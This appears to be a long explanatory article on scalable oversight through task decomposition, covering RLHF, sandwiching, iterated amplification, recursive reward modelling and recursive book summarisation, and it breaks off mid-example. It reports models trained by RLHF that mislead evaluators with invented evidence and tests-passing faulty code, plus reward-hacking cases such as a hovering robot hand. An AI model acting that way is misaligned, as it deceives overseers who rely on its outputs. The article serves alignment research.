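# Learned task decomposition: supervising stronger AI models through subtasks that weaker overseers can judge

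## What does it mean to supervise a model through subtasks?

Learned task decomposition is a way of supervising an AI model on work that a person cannot check as a whole. The work is split into smaller pieces, a person judges the pieces, and those judgements become feedback on the complete job. The decomposition is "learned" when a model does the splitting and gets better at it through training. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and is meant to address a weakness in the standard way of training language models.

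That standard way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to score well on the predictions. The ratings measure approval, which differs from correctness wherever people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In a well-known robotics example described by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked the same to the people watching.

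Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between human approval and correctness in language models. They asked people to judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for a question about a long story and ten minutes for a computer program, and checked the verdicts against known correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

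These were small models, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each. An evaluator who spent an afternoon on one program would surely catch more errors, but training needs thousands of verdicts, too many for people to spend that long on each.

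Scalable oversight means methods that let people give reliable feedback on AI work they could not judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) focused on supervisors' limited time. In its example, a cleaning robot's real score comes from a detailed human inspection, but the robot has to learn from a few inspections and many easily measured proxies, such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) focused on supervisors' limited ability, since the system may outperform them at most of the skills the task requires. Splitting a task can help with either problem. Almost all of this is still research, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable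 oversight protocol in production.

### A budget for a clinic

Suppose the manager of a small clinic, a nurse by training, asks a model for next year's budget. The model returns a 300-row spreadsheet showing £1,000,000 of income, £960,000 of costs and a surplus of £40,000, and advises her to hire a part-time physiotherapist for £35,000. She cannot audit all of this, but she can compare the rent with the lease, and she knows who belongs on the payroll.

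The manager is the overseer, the person (or weaker model standing in for a person) who judges or corrects the stronger model. Checking the rent is a subtask, one part of a decomposition, chosen in the hope that it will be easier to do or judge than the whole. The decomposer is whoever or whatever chose that subtask. Recomposition turns the manager's ticks and crosses into a verdict on the budget.

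She won't be able to judge some rows, such as the one that puts the ultrasound machine's yearly depreciation at £6,000. Splitting that row further might help, because she can look up what the machine cost and ask the technician how long it will last. She still won't know whether the accounting rule that combines those two numbers is the right one.

### What comes apart

Decomposition can act on four different things, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

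Decomposition can apply to the work itself. The model drafts a staffing plan, the manager checks it, the model forecasts income from the approved plan, and so on, so each step builds on work she has already checked. According to BlueDot Impact, OpenAI summarised whole books this way in 2021. The model summarised pages, then chapters from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries. A person could check a chapter summary against the page summaries without reading the book.

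Splitting a finished answer starts after the model has produced all 300 rows, by whatever method it used. The manager then checks the rows one at a time. Because the parts come from the answer, this check can miss omissions. If the model left out the clinic's insurance, for example, there is no insurance row for the manager to check.

The evaluation can be split too. The question "is this a good budget?" can be divided into narrower ones, such as whether it covers every contract the clinic has signed, whether it keeps a reserve, and whether it can cover wages in March. Someone checking these may notice the missing insurance. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) score documents this way in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, breaking the target into single requirements and reporting the fraction that the model's document satisfies.

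Finally, a user's request may not fully specify what they want. "Make us a budget" leaves open whether the manager would rather shorten opening hours or postpone repairs. Zhou and colleagues built their main method around this problem, with website design as the task. The model builds a tree of topics and gives the user options to pick or rank for each one. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know, and the model uses the answers to revise the rest of the tree. This helps an overseer say what she wants before the model starts, but it helps much less with checking afterwards whether she got it.

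### Who does the splitting

The simplest decomposer is a fixed rule, such as "summarise each page" or "check every row above £5,000". *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey that treats decomposition as a way to get better answers, describes such designs as efficient and low in variance, since no model has to plan the steps. But fixed rules are rigid, so the manager's rule would miss forty padded rows of £4,900 each.

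A person can also choose the subtasks. The manager knows her clinic, though she may not know where budgets usually go wrong. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes from 2023, quotes OpenAI's assumption that someone who cannot perform or judge a whole task can still identify clear, smaller components of a given piece of it. Iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate an overseer who delegates subquestions to the model's current version, depends on that assumption.

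A third possibility is to prompt an existing model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each test question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and answer them all. When its stated confidence in an answer was below 0.8, a lay rater also answered that subtask. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Nobody had trained it to make splits that help people, and this caused problems in deception detection. When given a conversation to check for signs of deception, the model split up the conversation's topic. A chat about gardening became a list of gardening subtasks, none of which was to check whether the AI in the chat was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy did not improve on any of the three deception datasets.

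Learned decomposition in the full sense trains the decomposer on some measure of how much its splits help. One such measure, assistive value, scores a split by how well and how quickly a human can use it to repair the model's attempt. Zhou and colleagues come close to full learned decomposition. They penalised their question-asking model whenever a simulated user answered "don't care", and the share of requirements satisfied rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. But a separate model that they did not train kept the tree up to date, so the training improved the questioning more than the splitting.

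### Two conditions

All of these arrangements require that the parts be easier for the overseer to judge than the whole, and that her verdicts on the parts support a verdict on the whole.

The rent row meets the first condition, but the depreciation row does not, at least without help. It is harder to tell from the spreadsheet whether the second condition is met. Suppose the income forecast assumes that the clinic will open on Saturdays, as the board has agreed, but the payroll lists the current staff on their current five-day week. The manager checks each against its own document and correctly approves both. Yet staffing the Saturdays would cost £55,000, which turns the £40,000 surplus into a £15,000 deficit. So after every part has been checked, someone still has to judge whether the parts cover everything, whether they describe the same clinic, and whether the result justifies hiring a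 new physiotherapist. A subtask to check whether income and payroll assume the same opening hours would have caught the error, but only if the decomposer had thought to include it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds an obstacle to meeting each condition. If a task is fuzzy, meaning it has no clear criteria for success, its subtasks still require judgement. And existing protocols have no way to recombine subtasks whose verdicts are uncertain and correlated. Correlation matters because the same twenty ticks from the manager can mean very different chances that all twenty rows are right. If she is 95% sure of each row and the possible errors are independent, the chance is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. If all twenty rows depend on a single guess about wage inflation and are right or wrong together, the chance is 95%.

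Higher accuracy can also be mistaken for better oversight. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, raters working through subtasks scored 25 points higher than unaided raters on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. But the system sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks there, so the model must have supplied nearly all of the improvement. The experiment was also small, with 122 test questions spread over eight datasets.

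*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results from a similar scheme, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions that the model got wrong on its own, which are the ones a supervisor is there to catch, the panels' accuracy dropped from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison is observational, so the subtasks may not be responsible for the whole drop.

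### Sandwiching

If the overseer cannot tell whether the answer is right, testing any such method requires someone else who can. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a test she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model using the method being tested, and the experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. In the clinic, an accountant would see the budget only after the manager had approved it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces an earlier form of the idea to Irving and Askell in 2019.

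Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment on this plan, in simplified form. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it. One task was MMLU, a set of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too short to read a story of about 5,000 words. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it.

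| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates; no time limit on QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

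People working with the assistant did much better than either alone, but still worse than the experts. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. They dropped one participant from each task for scoring too high unaided (84% and 89%), which left four. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, information no real overseer would have. The combined vote was overconfident, as it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY when its confidence reached the maximum of 99%.

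Participants had a plain chat window and could use it as they pleased, so the experiment did not test decomposition. Some of those working on MMLU invented a small decomposition themselves. They asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which helped them spot inconsistencies. The QuALITY group mostly did not do this, perhaps for lack of time. Later work adopted the experiment's test design.

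Later work filled the layers of that design differently. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, on website requirements, all three layers were language models: one played the non-expert user, another wrote the document and a third graded it against the target. With GPT-5 as the writer, their tree of small choices satisfied a 0.670 share of the requirements, compared with 0.503 for ordinary back-and-forth conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 0.618, compared with 0.597 for a coding tool that asked the user nothing. They also checked the simulated user against real interactions and had one hired non-expert work through ten cases, where scores also rose as the interaction went on.

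Tasks suitable for sandwiching are getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues, whose experiment was not strictly sandwiching, also needed questions with reliable answers that current models often miss, and they kept only eight of more than forty candidate benchmarks. Cotra had foreseen that sandwiching would stop being possible once a model was better than every human at the task, because the experiment needs experts who are better than the model. She guessed that a method that had worked across several subjects and levels of human skill, without any help from the experts, would probably keep working a little past that point.

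## How can judgements on easy subtasks train a model for hard tasks?

Training a model requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. For a game of Go, a program can provide that signal by checking who won, and for a short summary, a person can provide it by reading the text. Neither can provide it for the design of a city's transit system, because the evidence arrives years after the choice and anyone who judges the design sooner is partly guessing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks like this as "beyond human scale" and proposes building the signal from the answers to easier questions.

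The method of iterated amplification came out of OpenAI in October 2018. A month later, a group mostly at DeepMind published a similar method that splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. OpenAI's 2021 book-summarising project used a simplified mixture of the two.

### The loop

The method needs a human expert, whom Christiano and colleagues call H, and a model, X, which initially answers at random. H receives a question that is too hard to answer unaided and writes a subquestion for X. After reading X's answer, H writes the next subquestion, which can depend on the earlier answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the results into an answer to the original question. H and several copies of X together form the "amplified" system, Amplify(X).

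X then trains to predict the team's answer from the question alone, skipping the subquestions. If that works, X becomes a better assistant, so H can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and those answers become the next training targets. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the procedure as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

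No real expert could keep this up, since X needs a huge number of examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained another model, H′, to imitate the expert. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help and leaves a transcript of each, containing the question, the subquestions, X's answers and H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict what H wrote, which means both the subquestions and the final answer.
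3. H′ takes H's place and, together with X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

H has to keep writing transcripts as X trains, because X's subanswers are mostly nonsense early in training and mostly right later, and H′ has to learn what H does in both situations.

So learned decomposition was part of the idea from the beginning, with H′ as the decomposer. But H′ is scored in training only on whether it picks the subquestion H would have picked, not on whether that subquestion helped, so it isn't trained to split questions better than H does. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated enough X might eventually take over finding useful subquestions, but they did not train it to do so.

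The decomposition only generates training data, so X doesn't have to split questions itself. It can reach the same answers another way, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues wanted this freedom because solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. But it can make X harder to oversee, because H can read the subquestions and subanswers behind a training example but may have no such record when the finished X answers a new question.

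The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. As *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains, one part of the program learned to guess good moves quickly. A slow search of 1,600 steps used those guesses to find a better move, and the guessing part then trained to predict the search's choice. Better guesses made the search stronger, which gave the guessing part better moves to learn from. In iterated amplification, H and the copies of X replace the search. Unlike the tasks amplification is meant for, Go has rules that determine who wins. OpenAI describes AlphaGo Zero's training as reinforcing a signal that already exists, whereas amplification has to construct one, and the only definition of a good answer is whatever H does when combining the pieces.

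### One question, two rounds

One of the tasks from 2018 is simple enough to follow by hand. Take a table that sends each number from 1 to 8 to another number:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The question is where six steps from 1 lead. H can look up any single step and always gets the correct entry, but has to ask X about longer ones. H's rule is to halve the number of steps. To answer a question about 2k steps, H finds where k steps lead and then where k more lead from there. For 2k + 1 steps, H does the same and then looks up one more step. If σ stands for the table, then σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

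In the first round X answers at random, so H can't answer the six-step question, which requires asking X about three steps. But H can answer the three-step question alone, because half of three, rounded down, is one step, which H can read from the table. The table sends 1 to 3 and 3 to 6, and the extra step goes from 6 to 2. "Three steps from 1 lead to 2" becomes a training example for X, along with many others about different starting points and tables.

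By the second round, X has learned to answer questions about two and three steps. H splits the six-step question in half and first asks where three steps from 1 lead. X answers 2. H then asks where three steps from 2 lead, and X answers 7. H gives 7 as the final answer, and "six steps from 1 lead to 7" becomes a training example. Following all six steps in the table confirms the answer, but nobody had to do this to produce the example.

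After learning from this round, X can directly answer any question of up to seven steps. The next three rounds raise that limit to 15, 31 and then 63 steps, the length of the longest questions in the experiment. In the actual runs, the rounds overlapped because all four processes ran continuously. H′ generated most of the questions.

### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle came with a set of facts, such as a table or a network, that grew from size 8 to size 64 as the model improved.

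| Task | Typical question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k steps through the table lead? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable, which is defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | 24,000 |
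| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching this pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised training, in which the model sees the correct answer to every question. Amplification learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the answers that supervised training was given. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for this result, since amplification came close to supervised training without being given the answers.

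The two methods differ more in how much an expert would have to supply. Supervised training took tens of millions of worked answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Amplification needed so few because H′ only had to learn how to split questions and combine their answers, which is much simpler than learning to solve the whole puzzle.

But the saving depends heavily on the tasks. H was a short handwritten program in these experiments, not a person, and its rule for permutation powering fits on one line. A few thousand examples are plenty for learning such a rule. The experiments don't show how many examples a model would need to imitate a transport planner, and Christiano and colleagues said that realistic tasks would require many more. They also acknowledged that the experiments didn't test whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into subtasks. The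 experiments do support a narrower claim, that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without the process collapsing. That wasn't obvious beforehand, because X starts out answering at random and its training targets depend on its own answers.

H never saw the whole table or network, only single facts looked up on request. So in principle, a person could supervise answers about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, if each question breaks down into questions about smaller stretches of text. The subquestions did not always have to be smaller than the original question. To find the first step of a shortest path, H asked X that same question, got a rival suggestion (sometimes by asking X again and sometimes by picking a neighbouring point at random) and kept the one that looked closer to the destination. Repeating this gradually improves the suggestions, which is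 more like checking and revising a draft than dividing up a job.

X was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on each deeper level of question, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. Every recursive scheme faces the problem of how far such losses in accuracy can build up.

For real tasks, the method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is easier than running a human team because the copies can work one after another, there are no office politics, and the collaboration can be very inefficient. X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. For the transit system, they sketched but never ran a tree of subquestions, with usefulness, cost and risk at the top and items such as waiting times, maintenance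 and interest rates further down.

### People consulting copies of themselves

If the training worked perfectly, X would answer exactly as the team would. When H asked X a subquestion, H would in effect be asking another H who also had assistants, and so on. Christiano called this idealised arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes introduced it on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, as a model of what makes an answer good. A good answer is what a person would say after thinking for longer and with more resources, and one way to define that is to let the person ask copies of themselves subquestions, which the copies can answer in the same way.

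The permutation task has a small version of this tree. To answer a 63-step question by the halving rule, one H asks two 31-step questions, each of which leads to two 15-step questions, and so on down to 16 three-step questions, which need only the table. This takes 31 copies of H. A ten-level tree in which each person asked ten subquestions would contain about 1.1 billion people, and an hour from each would add up to roughly 127,000 years of work. Nobody proposes to run HCH for this reason, and the goal is instead to train a model to approximate it.

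Its supporters expected such a tree to inherit the overseer's intentions, because people make all the choices in it. In the transit example, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs in twenty years. In ordinary reinforcement learning, those decisions have to be written into a reward function, and a capable model will exploit whatever the function leaves out. In the tree, the people combining subanswers make those decisions as they arise, using their own judgement. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgements along with the skill.

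The argument then proceeds one level at a time. At the bottom level, people answer simple questions as they intend to. If the assistants at one level answer as the overseer would want, a careful person using them should also answer harder questions as the overseer would want. If training preserves this property, every later version of X will have it too.

Each of those steps can fail, and training seems to me the weakest. It compares answers, so it can't distinguish a model that shares the overseer's aims from one that gives the same answers for other reasons and would behave differently in other situations.

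*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* pairs amplification with a separate safeguard, in which the amplified system inspects the model itself whenever the training target changes.

The tree can also go wrong without any training. If everyone passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. If questions can circle back to where they started, several different sets of answers may satisfy the definition, and some of them are bad. In one bad set, every answer is a message so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it to the person above. A cautious overseer could refuse to read long or strange answers from below, but the more the overseer refuses, the less the tree can do. Some kinds of thinking may also be impossible to split into subtasks, though this is disputed.

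### Splitting the evaluation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts instead from the observation that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Most educated people can tell whether a novel's plot is coherent, though few can write a good novel. So it may be enough for an overseer to split up the judging rather than the writing.

Recursive reward modelling is a proposal that builds on the method behind RLHF. The user first trains an agent, A₁, in the ordinary way to help with evaluation. The user then judges the work of a more capable agent, A₂, with A₁'s help, and those judgements train A₂'s reward model. A₂ can in turn help the user judge A₃.

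In their example, A₂ writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how each character develops and assess the flow of the prose. These tasks are all narrower than writing the novel, and the user can train the assistants on them with ordinary feedback. In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and an assistant checks that the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately.

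Under iterated amplification, the clinic manager would build the budget from answers to her subquestions. Under recursive reward modelling, the model could write the budget by any method, and she would score it with the help of an assistant that, say, compares the payroll with the opening hours. Leike and colleagues classed their method as a form of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of imitation. The two proposals are more similar than they look, since Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would use the amplified team to define a reward.

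Because the agent can write the budget in any way, the split of the evaluation has to be exhaustive, as Leike and colleagues pointed out. If no assistant checks some aspect of the work, the agent can push that aspect in any direction without losing reward. They reproduced an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted. To find gaps in the split, they suggested that one agent propose a split and another criticise it by naming what it omits. They also suggested scoring the split by its eventual results in the real world. Both ideas would train the splitter on something other than imitation, which was the only training H′ had.

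They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Some problems have the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where φ is a test that is easy to run. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Ordinary reward modelling has this form, because the agent proposes x and the user checks it. Adding an assistant gives "there is an x such that for every y, φ(x, y)". The agent might propose a budget x meant to cover wages in every month y. The assistant looks for the worst month, and the user checks only that one. With k levels of agents, the user can handle problems with k such alternations of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues introduced the analogy earlier in 2018 for debate between AI systems.

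It makes a good case that a small amount of checking can achieve a lot. But it assumes that the user's final check is always right and that the assistant finds the worst month. If φ is a question such as whether the prose flows, the user's answer is an opinion that may change, and the logic doesn't cover that.

Leike and colleagues ran no experiments on the recursive scheme, and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would achieve alignment. They argued that if mistakes at each level stay within bounds, the whole chain of agents could be shown to be aligned by an argument like mathematical induction, but they left open whether mistakes do stay within bounds. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that even with an accurate reward model, people would still need tools for looking inside the reward model and the agent to catch deceptive behaviour.

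### Whole books, a passage at a time

The first large test was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise novels. Christiano and Leike, who had each led one of the two 2018 proposals, managed the team.

A fixed rule split each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), at a chapter break or other natural boundary where possible. The model summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary remained. An average book produced about 200 passages and 20 groups, and usually needed three rounds of combining. With each piece of text, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, which gave it rough context on what had happened so far.

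Since every subtask was to summarise a short text, one model could do them all. It first learned to imitate summaries written by hired labellers, and was then trained by RLHF, with labellers comparing pairs of its own summaries. Each summary was rewarded separately. A summary of chapter three, for example, got no extra reward for making the next level's summary easier to write, so the training never directly measured whether summaries were useful to whoever combined them.

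Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given, which above the lowest level meant other summaries, so they did not have to read the whole book. This saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a labeller more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, together over 50 times as long as a single subtask. In the time that labellers spent on 100,000 judgements and sample summaries, they could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

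It also meant that a labeller could approve a falsehood. If a passage summary wrongly reported a wedding, a chapter summary that repeated the error would look accurate to the labeller. Wu and colleagues had considered a stricter version, in which labellers judge each summary against the book itself and use the lower summaries only as an aid. They put it off because their models could read only a little text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' task harder.

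The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all published too late for the model to have seen them. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote a summary each, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), gives the average rating of the human-written summaries as about 6. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones.

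Reinforcement learning clearly helped the large model, and in a smaller test on opening passages it also made better use of labellers' time. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and labellers could produce comparisons about three times as fast as summaries.

The most encouraging result for oversight came from a version trained only on the opening section of each book, meaning the first 10 to 13 passages and the single summary that combined them. On whole books, it did about as well as versions trained at every level. Human feedback on small, early pieces was therefore enough to produce a model that could summarize at every level of the tree. However, extra feedback on the higher levels brought no improvement, and the last large model to train on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues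 could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug.

### Errors in the joins

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than any individual subtask. Labellers who saw only one step at a time were fairly satisfied with each step, but those who had read the book were much less satisfied with the final summary.

Some of the mistakes began in the lowest-level summaries, where the model lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions, a problem that probably got worse each time it merged summaries. In one summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's brother dies of an overdose under the name Buzz and,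 a paragraph later, dies of an overdose again under the name Nana, though each account may have been a passable summary of some passage.

Other faults came from what the lower levels left out. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Summaries of books that jump around in time were muddled, and many summaries read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues pointed to mystery novels, in which a detail from chapter two may matter in chapter thirty, but the summary of chapter two has already dropped it. A slow build-up of resentment between two characters is even harder to capture, because no single instance of it is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

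Labellers also agreed less with one another about which combined summary was better when they found the input summaries less coherent. So the feedback was least reliable near the top of the tree, where the model writes the final summary.

The tree did help people to trace errors. Someone who doubted a statement in the final summary could follow it down, level by level, to the passage it came from, which is impossible when a model produces the summary in one go. This helps people find false statements much more than omissions.

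Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of splitting might fix some of these problems, and a small side experiment gives this some support. They tested whether the summaries contained enough to answer questions about a story. With the ordinary tree, they judged that 10 out of 100 questions could be answered correctly. When they added the question to the instructions at every level, so that each subtask became "answer this, or summarise whatever is relevant to it", the number rose to 29. The text was still split mechanically, and only the subtasks had changed. The sample was small and the researchers did the judging themselves, but the result suggests that a model does subtasks better when its instructions include the overall goal.

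### Since 2021

The limit on input length that shaped the book experiment has mostly disappeared. Wu and colleagues' models could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in 2024, could take in a million tokens, enough for several novels. A model that can read the whole chapter doesn't have to guess whether the man wants to dance or to marry. Cutting books into 450-word passages is obsolete as a way of producing summaries, and the 2021 ratings are weak evidence of what models can do now.

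People still take 12 hours to read a book, so judging the summary remains a problem. Models that accept longer inputs make the stricter version that Wu and colleagues postponed more practical. The model can summarise the whole book in one go, and the labeller can check the result using chapter summaries, answers to specific questions and the original text. That would be closer to recursive reward modelling than the 2021 experiment was. But it would depend on the labeller noticing when the help is wrong, and the raters in Shi and colleagues' 2026 study did worse with subtasks than without them on the questions that the model had got wrong.

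Other researchers have since tried to use narrow judgements on tasks that don't divide neatly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes Wu and colleagues' approach as one for "tasks that are easily decomposable" and instead relies on specialists who can each judge part of a question. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the one option in their own field is correct.

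With enough of these rejections, we can estimate a model's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers. If each question has K options and the model avoids the rejected option in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many questions to be as precise as an estimate based on known answers. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, so these verdicts can serve as a training signal too. But the method requires a fixed list of options and a specialist for each, which aren't available for a task like a clinic's budget.

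No laboratory is publicly known to have trained a frontier model by iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling in 2025 or 2026. That fits what *Comprehension Audits* found about scalable oversight in general. Laboratories publish only part of their training methods, so private use is possible. The public evidence for these methods still comes mainly from experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, in which a program replaced the expert, and one large experiment on books, in which a fixed rule split the task.

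## How can a model learn to produce breakdowns that help people?

A fixed rule split the novels, and H′ learned only to copy an expert's splits. Training a decomposer to be helpful requires a way to measure how much its breakdowns help people. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took faulty programs written by GPT-4, split each in several ways, and timed how quickly programmers could repair each version. Wen also led the 2024 study of RLHF and misleading answers.

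In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that solve puzzles. Each puzzle describes the input a program will receive and what it must print, with a few worked examples. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test in a larger, hidden set. These puzzles suited the purpose because both people and models found them hard in 2024, and because anyone with the hidden tests can score a program at any stage of its repair.

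The method splits up a finished answer. GPT-4 first writes a whole program, usually as one tangled block. The decomposer then reorganises the program into functions, which serve as the subtasks. Each function is a named piece of code that does one job, and the decomposer adds a short description of that job.

GPT-4 did slightly worse when it wrote its programs in separate functions from the start, solving 16.7% of one set of problems instead of 18.3%. Using those programs would also have made the comparison harder to interpret, because the programs people repaired would have differed in content as well as in how they were split.

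### Putting a number on help

Wen and colleagues call their measure assistive value, or AssistV. It adds up the quality of a person's program over the time spent repairing it:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here A is the decomposed program, Aₜ is the person's version of it after t minutes, eval is the share of tests that this version passes, and T is the length of the session. The value η is the area under the line on a graph of tests passed against time.

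Suppose two people each spend an hour repairing the same faulty program, starting from different splits. With the first split, the program passes 40% of its tests for the first 40 minutes. The person then fixes a bug, and the program passes 70% for the remaining 20 minutes. The assistive value is 0.4 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 30. With the second split, the other person fixes that bug after 12 minutes and the last one 18 minutes later, so the program passes every test for the remaining 30 minutes. The assistive value is 0.4 × 12 + 0.7 × 18 + 1 × 30 = 47.4. The maximum for an hour is 60.

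The measure combines speed and final quality, so very different repairs can get the same score. Someone who is stuck at 40% for 50 minutes and then fixes everything scores 30, the same as the person who never got past 70%. A contest would accept only the fully repaired program. The comparison also depends on session length. If the session ran another hour and neither person changed anything, the complete repair would lead 90 to 72.

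### Learning from five pairs

To collect data, the researchers sampled five splits of each faulty program from a mix of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (its predecessor), and Code-LLaMA-13B (a smaller open model). Programmers repaired these versions in timed sessions, then each wrote a critique of how the split had helped or hindered the work.

The researchers then looked for pairs of splits of the same program whose assistive values differed substantially and whose critiques matched, so that one person praised what the other had missed. Different people worked on the two splits, because anyone repairing the same program a second time would remember the bug. A gap between their scores might therefore only mean that one was the better programmer. Matching critiques make it more likely that the split caused the gap.

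One pair concerns a puzzle about two pirates and a row of numbered chests. In each move, a pirate picks a number x and takes one coin each from chests x, 2x and 2x + 1, all of which must be in the row. The program must print the smallest number of moves that empties every chest, or −1 if this is impossible.

The program in this example was wrong. Once the higher-numbered chests are empty, clearing chests 2x and 2x + 1 takes as many moves as there are coins in the fuller one. The program used the number of coins in the emptier one, and printed the number of coins left over instead of the number of moves. For chests that hold 1, 2 and 3 coins, it prints 1, but the right answer is 3.

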